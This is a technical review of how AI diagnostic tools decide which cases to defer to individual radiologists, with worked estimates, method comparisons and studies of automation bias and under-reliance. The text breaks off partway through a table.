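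Readers also perform differently in a test. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) reports that nine radiologists performed better, and differed less from each other, in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms in an experiment. Test scores may therefore overstate the spread in accuracy among radiologists, which would make *k* too small. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found reasonable agreement between the two settings if readers had access to earlier images. However, they found this agreement for the group's performance, and a personal boundary needs it for each individual.

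The frequency of disease may also affect a radiologist's accuracy. Miglioretti and colleagues describe an experiment in which six radiologists missed 30% of cancers inserted into their ordinary work, where about 1% of cases had cancer, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test set where half the cases did. The settings differed in other ways too, so frequency may not be the whole reason. Deferral also changes the frequency. If an AI closes 63% of examinations as normal and hardly any of them contain cancer, the rate among the remaining cases rises from 6 per 1,000 to about 16, which neither a half-cancer test set nor the radiologist's old reports quite match.

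Taking a test may change how a radiologist performs. Qenam and colleagues followed 41 readers and found that higher test-set sensitivity correlated with a larger later improvement in cancer detection rate in the clinic (a correlation of 0.69). All of them took a test set, so the study can't show that the test caused the improvement. The readers who improved had started with lower detection rates than the others and ended with higher ones, which looks partly like regression to the mean.

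### Which cases to choose

The hospital usually learns the most from cases near the current deferral boundary. After 20 films, and with the group average weighted as 40 cases, the new reader's accuracy probably lies between 75% and 93%. Anywhere in that range, she should receive a film with 60% AI confidence, and the AI should keep a film with 98% confidence. A better estimate of her accuracy could change only who reads the films between 75% and 93%, so the hospital should mostly ask her about those. If her accuracy varies with the AI's confidence, her results on very easy or very hard films may not help much in finding the point where the two are equal.

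When disease is rare, a random sample of films near the boundary will include too few diseased ones. In the earlier cost example, one reader's lower boundary was a disease probability of 1.1%, where about 90 films in 91 are normal. To learn whether she would catch the disease in such films, the hospital has to look for confirmed cases with low AI scores.

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) suggests testing each radiologist on a few rounds of cases when an X-ray tool is introduced at a new hospital. The method starts with many candidate descriptions of where the radiologist makes errors. In each round, the radiologist reads cases for which the candidates' predictions differ, and the method discards every candidate that the answers contradict. If there are 100 candidates and each answer eliminates half of those left, seven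 answers are enough to narrow them to one.

In theory, the number of answers needed then grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy wanted, whereas with random cases it grows roughly with the square. But the proof assumes that one of the candidates describes the reader's errors perfectly. A real radiologist may read the same film correctly one day and incorrectly the next, and one such slip could permanently eliminate the best candidate. Charusaie and colleagues tested the selection method only on synthetic data, in which each case was a single number and the simulated human was always wrong on one side of a fixed point and right on the other.

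Oversampling hard cases also makes a radiologist look less accurate than she is. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 films, 800 easy and 200 hard, and she would be right on 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Her overall accuracy is 90%. The hospital gives her 40 films of each kind, and she gets 38 of the easy ones and 28 of the hard ones right. Her unweighted score is 66 out of 80, or 82.5%, which is 7.5 percentage points too low.

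The remedy is to weight each answer by the inverse of the film's chance of selection. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) gives the formula for an error rate, and the version for accuracy is

(1/*N*) × the sum, over the selected films, of (1 if the reader is right, otherwise 0) / *P*,

where *N* is the number of films in the whole pool and *P* is each film's chance of selection. An easy film had a 1 in 20 chance, so it counts 20 times. A hard one had a 1 in 5 chance and counts 5 times. The estimate is (38 × 20 + 28 × 5) / 1,000, or 90%. This works because a film that the hospital picks one time in 20 and then counts 20 times counts once on average. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) confirms it in experiments with 1,000 trials each, where the plain average was biased and the weighted estimates had a bias of about zero.

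Large weights make the estimate less stable, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out. A film with a 1% chance of selection counts 100 times, so one error on it lowers the accuracy estimate for 1,000 films by 10 percentage points. Weighting can still be worthwhile if the selection probabilities are well chosen. *Active Testing* (2021) reports that weighted selection can give much less variable estimates than random sampling.

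A hospital doesn't need the weights if it chose films only by AI confidence and wants the reader's accuracy at one confidence level. The unweighted average at that level is already right, so in the example, 70% is the correct figure for the hard films. The unweighted average is biased when the hospital combines the whole set into a single number, or when it also picked films for some other reason, such as a confirmed cancer.

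With several new radiologists, the hospital also has to decide which of them to ask about each film. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) pick one expert at random for each case. The probability that they ask that expert for an answer rises with the disagreement among the deferral rules still under consideration. They weight the answers in the same way. In their experiments, this method was as accurate as asking every expert about every case and used less than 40% of the queries.

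Once the tool is running, the radiologist sees only the films that the AI defers. This is the main problem with learning from live cases, because no weight can correct for films that had no chance of selection. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which the language model is fixed and the deferral system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If the hospital has set a radiologist's boundary too low, the films that would reveal the mistake stay with the AI. To detect the mistake, the hospital has to send her a random share of the films just above her boundary. If that share is one in 20, each of those films counts 20 times in the estimate of her accuracy.

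## Methods that adapt the deferral rule to a new reader

The shrinkage formula requires someone to choose how much weight to give the group average and which findings to count separately. Several research groups have instead trained neural networks on other readers' records to produce a deferral rule directly from a new reader's context set. Some other methods predict the answers a reader hasn't given, and others start with no record of the reader and adjust the rule while the tool is in use.

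### Learning to defer to a population

Tailor and colleagues treat each reader as a random draw from a population, so a system that has learned from some readers can adapt to another from a few examples. After training, the system handles a new reader in four steps.

1. The reader answers a small context set of past cases. Tailor and colleagues suggest a few "warm-up" diagnoses before the start of a shift.
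2. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each case into a list of 128 numbers. Its inputs are the image, the right answer and the reader's answer.
3. The encoder averages the lists. The result, ψ, is a numerical description of the reader.
4. For each new case, another network calculates a score for "defer" from the image and ψ. The reader gets the case if this score is at least as high as the score of every diagnosis.

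The scores for the diagnoses depend only on the image, so the AI's own answer is the same for every reader. During training, the developer repeats these steps with many readers and context sets, using a version of the surrogate loss in which the "defer" score also depends on ψ. Through training, the 128 numbers come to record whatever helps to predict where a reader will be right, without anyone specifying what that is.

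A list of facts about the reader, such as years in practice and certificates, could replace ψ. But in the experiment with 140 radiologists, such facts did not predict who would benefit from AI, so a reader's decisions are probably a better basis for adapting the rule.

Plain averaging gives every case in the context set the same weight. Tailor and colleagues also tried attention, which gives more weight to cases that resemble the new one:

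ψ(*x*) = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*_B *r*_B,

where *r*₁ to *r*_B are the lists for the B context cases, and the weights are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the new case *x*.

Suppose reader C from the earlier example gets 24 of 25 fluid films and 19 of 25 fracture films right. Her plain average is 86%. If the new film may show fluid and the fluid films get 90% of the weight, her weighted average is 94%. For a possible fracture, with the weights reversed, it is 78%. An AI that is 90% confident should therefore hand her the fluid film and keep the fracture film. The real encoder averages lists of numbers instead of scores, so even a plain average can preserve the difference between her fluid and fracture results to some extent. Attention should help more with differences within one diagnosis, such as when a reader sees large collections of fluid but misses small ones.

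Tailor and colleagues simulated that situation with photographs of 100 types of object, grouped into 20 categories. The AI had to name the category, and each simulated reader was always right on 12 of the 100 types. With context sets of 100 photographs, attention beat plain averaging and beat fine-tuning by a wider margin.

In the main experiments, the context sets held 50 cases for everyday photographs, 50 for traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions. That is about five for each of the ten kinds of photograph, but only about one for each of the 43 kinds of traffic sign. Tailor and colleagues did not vary these sizes, so the numbers are not estimates of how many cases a reader has to supply.

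The advantage over an average-reader system came from choosing better cases to defer, and it shrank as the readers became more alike. Limiting how many cases could go to the reader made the results less consistent. On traffic signs and skin lesions, the context encoder did at least as well as the average-reader system across different limits only when the readers were most diverse.

The test was also easier than the phrase "never-before-seen experts" suggests. Five of the ten readers in each evaluation had already taken part in training, and the other five were not always new kinds of reader. The skin-lesion readers differed only in which of the seven classes they specialised in, so a new reader would usually have had the same specialty as someone in the training group.

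### Fine-tuning an average-reader model

Fine-tuning starts with a system trained on the average reader and briefly trains it further on the new reader's context set. Tailor and colleagues allowed between 1 and 20 training steps. It is hard to know when to stop because too few steps leave the rule close to the one for the average reader, and too many fit it to answers the new reader got right or wrong by chance.

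Fine-tuning is slower than the context encoder, but the difference hardly matters because a hospital would fine-tune only once for each radiologist. In the reported timing test, processing 5,000 images took 248 seconds with fine-tuning and about 15 with the context encoder. The test drew a new reader for every eight images and repeated the fine-tuning each time, so fine-tuning took about 0.4 seconds per reader.

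A more serious drawback for a hospital is that their version of fine-tuning changes the last layer of the classifier as well as the "defer" score, so the AI's diagnosis of a film could depend on which radiologist is working. A locked product does not allow that, so the vendor would have to restrict fine-tuning to the deferral rule.

Developers can also prepare a system for fine-tuning by simulating that process during training, a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning. In their experiments, Tailor and colleagues found that this improved the choice of cases to defer compared with ordinary fine-tuning. However, they found it hard to keep both the classifier and the deferral rule accurate, and left the technique out of their main results.

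### A reader with no context set

A radiologist may start work before anyone has collected a context set. Tailor and colleagues tested this case by replacing the description of the reader with zeros. The AI then decided nearly 99% of cases itself. They call this safe because the system has no information about the reader.

The reasoning holds if most people who might be on duty are worse than the AI. That is doubtful even in the paper's own experiment, which used everyday photographs and set the chance that a reader knows the answer outside their special class to 0.95. This is the most diverse setting according to the appendix, but in the main text 0.95 means nearly identical readers. If the main text is right, every reader was correct on about 96% of photographs, and the AI should have deferred whenever it was less than 96% confident. If the appendix is right, readers were correct on only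 about 27%, and it made sense for the AI to decide almost every case itself.

In a clinic, the result could be dangerous. Suppose a new radiologist matches her colleagues' average accuracy of 87.5%, and the AI's confidence is again spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Under the average-reader rule, she would receive 75% of the films, and 89.1% of all films would be diagnosed correctly. If the AI kept every film, only 75% would be diagnosed correctly. That is about one extra error in every seven films, which the hospital could have avoided by using the average-reader rule.

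The failure would also be easy to overlook. A new login or a broken link to a radiologist's records could leave the system without a context set, and the only visible sign would be a shorter worklist. Nobody designed this behaviour, because training always included a context set. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee how the encoder will respond to an empty one, and a different network might defer everything. The same uncertainty applies to a context set of three cases if the encoder was trained only on sets of 50.

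A hospital should require the tool to use the average-reader rule until it has data on the new reader. Tailor and colleagues suggest training a second system for this purpose. Fine-tuning and shrinkage don't need a second system, because both start from the average-reader rule.

### Readers unlike those in training

A context set may not be enough if the new reader comes from a different population. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* reports that existing methods can fail with such readers and attributes the failure to how the methods represent diagnoses. The encoder receives "fluid" and "fracture" as fixed labels. If every training reader who was good at fluid was poor at fractures, the network can learn to recognise that type of reader and apply the matching deferral pattern. A radiologist who is good at both would then get the wrong rule.

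Under the proposed remedy, the system first estimates the reader's skill from the context set, using a Bayesian profile. A simple way to build this profile would be to apply the beta-binomial formula from the previous section to each diagnosis. The deferral network then receives the AI's confidence in its leading diagnosis and the reader's estimated skill on that diagnosis, but not the diagnosis itself. If the network has learned to defer when the AI is 80% confident and the reader is right 90% of the time, it will do so for both fluid and fractures, even if no reader in the training data was good at fractures.

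The paper proves that renaming the diagnoses leaves the decisions unchanged. It also reports better results with unseen readers on medical images and on ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs with answers from real people. An earlier paper, *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025), likewise found significant limitations in existing methods for unseen readers and proposed a Bayesian model of the reader. Because a fixed profile doesn't change from film to film, it can't express that a reader misses only small collections of fluid, a pattern that attention can in principle detect.

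*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training a deferral rule. It uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of plausible diagnoses for each case and controls how often the set contains the right one. It sends ambiguous cases to the reader who seems most suitable based on a small assessment set. With little data, this method matched or beat trained rules and needed up to 91.3% fewer answers from readers. But the AI's uncertainty alone determines which cases count as ambiguous, and the readers' abilities affect only who gets them. If only one radiologist is on duty, the method would therefore defer the same cases to a chest specialist as to a stand-in.

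### Predicting the answers a reader has not given

Most deferral methods train on a reader's answers to thousands of cases. In *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (2023), Hemmer, Thede and colleagues collect a few answers and predict the rest. They first train a network to diagnose the images, which also produces a compact numerical summary of each image. A smaller model then uses these summaries to predict whether the reader would be right.

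The smaller model also trains on images the reader has never seen. When it makes a confident prediction for one of these images, it learns to make the same prediction for a heavily distorted copy. Finally, it fills in the reader's missing answers, entering the correct diagnosis if it predicts the reader would be right and a random wrong one otherwise. Any standard deferral method can then train on the completed set.

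Hemmer and colleagues tested this on real reads of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They used the radiologist with the most reads, 2,350 films. They chose airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, as the finding because films with and without it were about equally common. With 12 of the radiologist's answers, six for each class, three deferral methods beat both the radiologist and the AI working alone. The methods reached 98.8% to 99.1% of the accuracy they had when trained on all of the radiologist's answers.

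This is the most relevant of the few-case results because the reads came from a real radiologist. It is less impressive than it looks, though, because the percentages are shares of total accuracy, not of the gain from adapting. If the fully trained system were right on 90% of films, 99% of that would be 89.1%. The 0.9-point loss is larger than the 0.56 points that a personal boundary added for readers A and B.

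It's also unclear how much the model learned about this particular radiologist. Hemmer and colleagues scored it on a scale that mainly rewards correct predictions that the reader is right. One version scored 92.3 with 8 answers and 92.0 with 500. If the radiologist was right on about 91% of films, a model that predicted "right" for every film would score about the same. The model may have learned from twelve answers only that a radiologist is usually right. In a simulation with a weaker reader and everyday photographs, the score rose from 79.7 with 40 answers to 87.0 with 5,000, so the model clearly learned more about that reader from the additional answers.

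The reference standard may also have helped, because it was the verdict of a three-radiologist panel that seems to have included the reader.

Differences in accuracy between age groups grew with all three deferral methods, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points on average. Differences between men and women shrank with two of the methods and grew slightly with the third. Hemmer and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic increase in bias, but a hospital that uses predicted answers should check accuracy by age.

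The models must be retrained for each new radiologist. One of the three deferral methods trains the classifier separately from the model of the reader's errors, then compares the two models' confidence on each case. That design would suit a locked product best, because only the reader model has to change for a new radiologist.

### Combining predicted answers with a context set

The context encoder of Tailor and colleagues can adapt to a new reader from 50 cases, but only after training on large numbers of answers from other readers, which the developer must supply. Hemmer and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed, but for one reader at a time. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) train a single model for a whole group. The model uses each reader's context set to predict that reader's missing answers, which gives a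 completed training set for everyone. They then train the system of Tailor and colleagues on these answers and reuse the encoder to adapt to new readers.

The experiments used ten simulated readers for each of three image collections. In collections with ten classes, each reader was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. The smallest experiments used two answers per class, or 20 per reader when there were ten classes. The published figures come from experiments with 100 answers per reader for clothing and everyday photographs, and 86 for traffic signs, or two for each of the 43 classes.

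| Share of images diagnosed correctly | AI alone | Average-reader rule | Fine-tuning | Context encoder without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 90.4% | 91.8% | 92.5% | 93.2% |
| Everyday photographs | 76.3% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Traffic signs | 74.8% | 90.2% | 91.6% | 92.9% |

In the tests on photographs and traffic signs, most of the improvement over the AI alone came from deferring at all. Adapting to the reader added 1.4 to 3.3 points over the average-reader rule, and attention made almost no difference. Ramgolam and colleagues chose a weak AI on purpose, because a strong one would have left little to defer, so the gains would probably be smaller with a good diagnostic tool.

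The figure of 20 cases refers to the readers whose answers the developer uses for training. For each new reader in the evaluation, the system still received a context set of 50 cases.

Every method did worse than the AI alone when readers knew only two of the ten classes of photograph. The context encoder without attention lost 0.9 points, and fine-tuning lost 12.3. A correct rule could not have done worse than the AI, because it could have stopped deferring. With readers who knew five classes, the context encoders gained 4.4 to 4.9 points over the AI, while fine-tuning and the average-reader rule still lost about 4. Adapting to the reader therefore reduced the losses with weak readers as well as increasing the gains with good ones.

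These readers made perfectly consistent errors, but radiologists' errors are less regular. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that their method needs a "clean" initial set, in which a reader is always right or always wrong on a given type of case. They didn't test the method on medical images, so it is unknown how much a radiologist's occasional lapses would worsen its performance.

### Learning while the tool is running

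The rule can also start without any record of the reader and change after each case. The system chooses an action, receives feedback on the result and updates its estimates. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because the system receives feedback only on the action it chose, just as a gambler sees only the payout of the machine he plays.

Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, tested a program called Modiste on 80 people recruited online. Modiste learns what help to show each person, such as an AI's answer or no help at all. The person always makes the decision, so the program does not defer cases. For each new question, the more successful version of Modiste looks up similar questions the same person has already answered and compares the person's error rates with each kind of help. It usually picks the kind with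 the lowest error rate, but gives a bonus to options it has tried less often.

Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste on two tasks. In the first, thirty people, only five per method, classified 100 animal pictures each. The researchers had altered some of the pictures and the help so that the AI was useful for some animals and a consensus of other people was useful for the rest. Over the last ten pictures, people using the successful version of Modiste made significantly fewer errors than people given any fixed kind of help or a policy learned from earlier participants. In the second task, fifty other people answered 60 multiple-choice questions each. Most did better with a language model's answers, and Modiste was no better than showing those answers every time. Personalisation therefore helped only in the picture task, where the researchers had built in a reason for it.

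Modiste requires immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, so a hospital could not use the same procedure on live screening cases. It could use archived cases with known outcomes, which would in effect be a context set that adapts to the reader as she works through it.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) applies the bandit approach to deferral. Each round begins with a case and a list of the readers on duty. The system either gives a diagnosis or picks a reader to give one, and the only feedback is whether that diagnosis was right.

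The system sometimes picks an option at random to gather information on those it would otherwise not choose. This exploration is a problem in medicine because the options include every diagnosis. Suppose the system explores on 5% of films, with two possible diagnoses and one reader. About 17 films in 1,000 would then get the diagnosis the AI considers less likely, which no hospital could accept.

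Sending a reader a few films from just above her boundary, as described earlier, is much safer. Suppose the new radiologist's accuracy is 87.5%, her boundary is in the right place, and she also receives one in 20 of the films on which the AI is between 87.5% and 95% confident. The AI would have done slightly better on those films, so the check adds one error in about 3,600 films. If her boundary is too high, her errors on the films she already receives will show it, so no extra films are needed.

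*To Defer or Not to Defer?* proves that some of this checking has to continue indefinitely when the AI's accuracy is uncertain. However accurate the AI seems at a given confidence level, its true accuracy there might be slightly too low, so that deferring would be better. Only an expert's answers at that level can settle this. The number of answers an efficient system needs grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so going from a thousand cases to a million only doubles it.

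Dang and colleagues prove that the expected extra loss from learning the rule, compared with using the best fixed rule of the same kind, grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T cases, or √T under more favourable conditions. Halving the guaranteed limit on extra loss per case therefore takes eight times as many cases under the first formula and four times as many under the second. The method allows readers to go off duty, return and change in accuracy. But it keeps a separate score for each reader in a known pool, so a radiologist from outside the pool would need a new score with no history. A hospital with few cases per radiologist would do better to start from the group average and refine it with live cases.

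### How the methods compare

None of these tests had a new radiologist work with a running deferral system. Neither Tailor and colleagues nor Ramgolam and colleagues compared their networks with a shrunken accuracy estimate for each finding, which a hospital could calculate in a spreadsheet. Until someone makes that comparison, a hospital with only 20 or 50 cases per reader has little reason to prefer the networks.

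| Method | Data from the new reader | Readers in the tests | Retraining for a new reader | Behaviour with an unfamiliar reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context encoder (Tailor and colleagues) | 50 cases, or 140 for skin lesions | Simulated | None | Kept nearly every case when it had no context set |
| Fine-tuning (Tailor and colleagues) | Same | Simulated | A few steps | Uses the average-reader rule until data arrive |
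| Skill profile without diagnosis names (*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*) | A small context set | Included real people's answers on photographs | None | Designed for readers unlike those in training |
| Conformal prediction (*No Need for Learning to Defer?*) | A small assessment set | Two datasets with several readers | None | Needs an assessment before it can choose between readers |
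| Predicted answers (Hemmer and colleagues) | 12 films in the X-ray test | Past reads by real radiologists, and simulated readers | Yes | Cannot adapt until someone collects answers and retrains it |
| Predicted answers with a context encoder (Ramgolam and colleagues) | 50 cases, after training on at least 20 from each earlier reader | Simulated | None | Adapted to new readers, but did worse than the AI alone with very weak ones |
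| Choosing help case by case (Bhatt and colleagues) | None at first, then 60 to 100 answers with immediate feedback | 80 real people, no clinicians | Updates as it runs | Starts with the same error estimate for every kind of help |
| Online deferral (Dang and colleagues) | None at first, then feedback on each chosen action | Synthetic and real-world datasets | Updates as it runs | Handles absences and drift in a known pool, but a newcomer needs a new score |

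## Automation bias and under-reliance when the reader sees the AI's opinion

A radiologist's accuracy on a deferred case depends partly on what the screen shows. Some systems show only the images, while others add a note that the AI has deferred, or display its answer, marks and confidence. The same radiologist may be more accurate with one display than another, so unaided accuracy can be the wrong number to use in the deferral rule.

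Suppose the screen shows the AI's answer. Let *a*₁ be the reader's accuracy on films where that answer is right, *a*₀ the reader's accuracy where it is wrong, and *c* the AI's calibrated confidence. The reader is then right with probability

*c* × *a*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *a*₀,

and the system should defer when this is at least *c*, which means when

*c* ≤ *a*₀ / (1 + *a*₀ − *a*₁).

Automation bias lowers *a*₀, because the reader accepts wrong answers. Under-reliance keeps *a*₁ lower than it could be, because the reader overrules right ones.

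Suppose a radiologist is right on 87.5% of films unaided. When she sees the AI's answer, she is right on 95% of the films where the AI is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. Seeing the answer therefore lowers her accuracy when the AI is less than 78.6% confident and raises it above that level. If her deferral boundary stays at 87.5% and the AI's confidence is again spread evenly from 50% to 100%, her average accuracy on deferred films falls to 84.1%. The formula gives a higher boundary of 92.3%, because near the boundary the AI is usually right and its answer helps her. A hospital that noticed the fall in her average accuracy might mistakenly lower the boundary instead.

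A reader who always copies the AI's answer is right as often as the AI, so the hospital pays for a reading that adds nothing to that answer.

### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

The best-known measurement of *a*₀ comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which records how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that was presented as an AI's, though no real AI was used. The suggestion was right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

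| Readers | Correct grade after a right suggestion | Correct grade after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). If each group's two percentages held at every level of AI confidence, the formula would put the boundary at 72% for the very experienced readers and 49% for the inexperienced ones. There would then be little reason for a tool that showed the inexperienced readers its answer to defer to them at all.

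Those boundaries shouldn't be taken literally. The researchers did not measure how the same radiologists graded without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging, so nobody knows how much of the gap the suggestions caused. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to grade, and a wrong BI-RADS grade does not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the readings had no clinical consequences and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than AI systems make in clinical use. The error-rate objection is fair for a tool that comments on every mammogram, but much weaker for deferral, because a deferral rule picks out the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. With the 87.5% boundary in the example above, the AI would be wrong on 31% of the deferred films, almost the same share as in the experiment. A real tool could at least show that its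 confidence was low. The radiologists in the experiment had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them good reason to trust the eleventh.

In the British study *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Readers apparently took the absence of a mark as reassurance, although the AI had not labelled these women healthy.

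Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference that seems too small to explain such a large drop in sensitivity. Perhaps they looked at the right places and judged them more leniently.

For the 14 healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. The scores shown beside the AI's marks may explain this. The software marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked for recall when unaided. Only two did so when they could see the AI's marks, which had scores of 35 and 10. Readers may have taken a low score to mean that the AI had detected the same spot and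 rated it as not very suspicious. Every reader read with AI second, so practice could also have helped.

The test set contained far more AI errors than a normal caseload would, but only 14 missed cancers. Even so, the drop in sensitivity is more convincing evidence of automation bias than the results of Dratsch and colleagues, because it was measured in the same readers on the same cancers.

In a study of brain scans, only the least experienced readers' ratings shifted clearly when they used AI. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised a false alarm on half the scans. The table shows how often readers rated the spot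 of the false alarm as certainly free of an aneurysm.

| Readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 residents with up to a year in neuroradiology | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| 3 board-certified radiologists | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| 3 board-certified neuroradiologists | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of these 30 readings with AI, up from 9 without it. But their readiness to follow the AI also raised their sensitivity for aneurysms from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop was not statistically significant. With three people in each group, the study can't show that the middle group is immune to automation bias, and it did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm.

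Two of the readers said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A radiologist may therefore act on an AI finding without believing it, and more experience would not necessarily change that.

Both studies that compared experience groups found that less experienced readers were easier to mislead, whereas Yu and colleagues found that years of experience did not predict who benefits from AI. These results are compatible because average benefit combines the harm from wrong advice with the gain from correct advice. The residents in the aneurysm study were easier to mislead, but they also gained the most from correct advice.

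In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested 92 radiologists on 15 mammography examinations. The radiologists tended to follow the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong. Explaining the suggestions with a heatmap of suspicious areas, or first showing the radiologists a video about the weaknesses of AI, did little to change this.

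Radiologists found more cancers with AI in *MASAI*, the Swedish screening trial, and *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) also reports better cancer detection with it. The problems described above therefore don't mean that AI advice usually harms readers.

### When radiologists give the AI too little weight

In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists relied too little on the AI. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them, so most would have done better by copying it. When they saw the AI's probabilities, their answers moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve.

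Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight the radiologists gave the AI. They worked with odds, the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent, and fitted this equation:

log odds with AI = *b* × log(factor by which the AI's score changes the odds) + *d* × log(the radiologist's own odds).

An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1 if the factor includes only what the AI adds to the reader's own information. The best-fitting model had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88.

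Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of fluid at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI has independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 10. The correct probability is then 71%, but with the estimated weights she says 35%.

Distrust doesn't seem to explain the under-reliance. The radiologists had seen the AI's accuracy figures and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate.

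The radiologists also made a mistake that Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. They updated their assessments as if the AI's score were separate evidence. But the AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken into account much of what the AI reports.

Suppose 10% of patients have fluid. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based only on the same shadow. Its score adds no new information, so she should stay at 30%. But compared with the 10% base rate, the score looks like evidence that multiplies the odds by 3.9. With the estimated weights, she moves to 40%.

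This explains a pattern that under-weighting alone can't. When the AI was uncertain, with scores between about 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw its score gave higher probabilities than those who didn't, and they became less accurate. Seeing the score helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. The loss of accuracy on uncertain cases is a problem for deferral, since those are usually the cases a tool hands over.

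The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 describe the group, but individual radiologists varied, and 48% of them did better on average with AI. The estimates also depend on a particular model of how people update their beliefs, and Agarwal and colleagues had not preregistered that part of the analysis. However, the drop in accuracy with uncertain AI scores comes directly from the experiment and doesn't depend on that belief-updating model.

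### How both findings can hold

A reader who uses an AI as well as possible will do worse on the cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of films and an AI on 90%, their mistakes are unrelated, and there is no sign of how sure either is. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the AI is more likely to be right, so she should always follow it. Her overall accuracy then rises from 80% to 90%, but her accuracy on the films where the AI is wrong falls from 80% to zero.

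An experiment limited to those films would record an extreme case of automation bias. The results of Dratsch and colleagues and of Taib and colleagues therefore show that radiologists use the AI's advice. To show that radiologists use it too much, researchers would also have to measure how much it helps them when the AI is right, in a study where the AI makes errors at a realistic rate.

Advice can also change a decision when the reader gives it too little weight. The radiologist who raised her estimate from 20% to 35%, when she should have raised it to 71%, would now order a follow-up test if her threshold was 30%. If the AI was wrong, her decision would count as automation bias, even though she gave the advice too little weight.

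Dratsch and colleagues also showed readers a definite AI grade after ten correct ones in a row, while Agarwal and colleagues showed them probabilities, many of them intermediate. A suggestion has more room to change a reader's answer in choosing between neighbouring grades than in deciding whether a finding is present. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

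The two mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues found partly cancel each other. If the radiologist with the faint shadow had given the AI full weight but still counted the shadow twice, she would have moved from 30% to 62% instead of to 40%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows in theory that some distrust of the AI protects readers who double-count. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that double-counting does no net harm if the reader and the AI rely on mostly different information. If they share some of it, a weak AI makes the reader worse, and only a good enough one makes up for the double-counting. A hospital that simply urges its radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore lower their accuracy.

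### How reliance changes over time

Experiments last hours or weeks, but a radiologist may work with the same tool for years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight American sites, which introduced the tool between 2019 and 2022. The tool moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue and showed an alert, but it did not defer any cases.

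Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot, and this hardly changed. They rejected 30% of its clot flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off.

This could be learning. Radiologists may have found out from later cases that the flags were usually right. It could also be automation bias, if they gradually stopped checking. The agreement rate can't tell these apart, because it does not show how many flags were right. Both of these invented histories fit the published figures:

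| Per 100 AI flags | Learning | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 88 | 70 |
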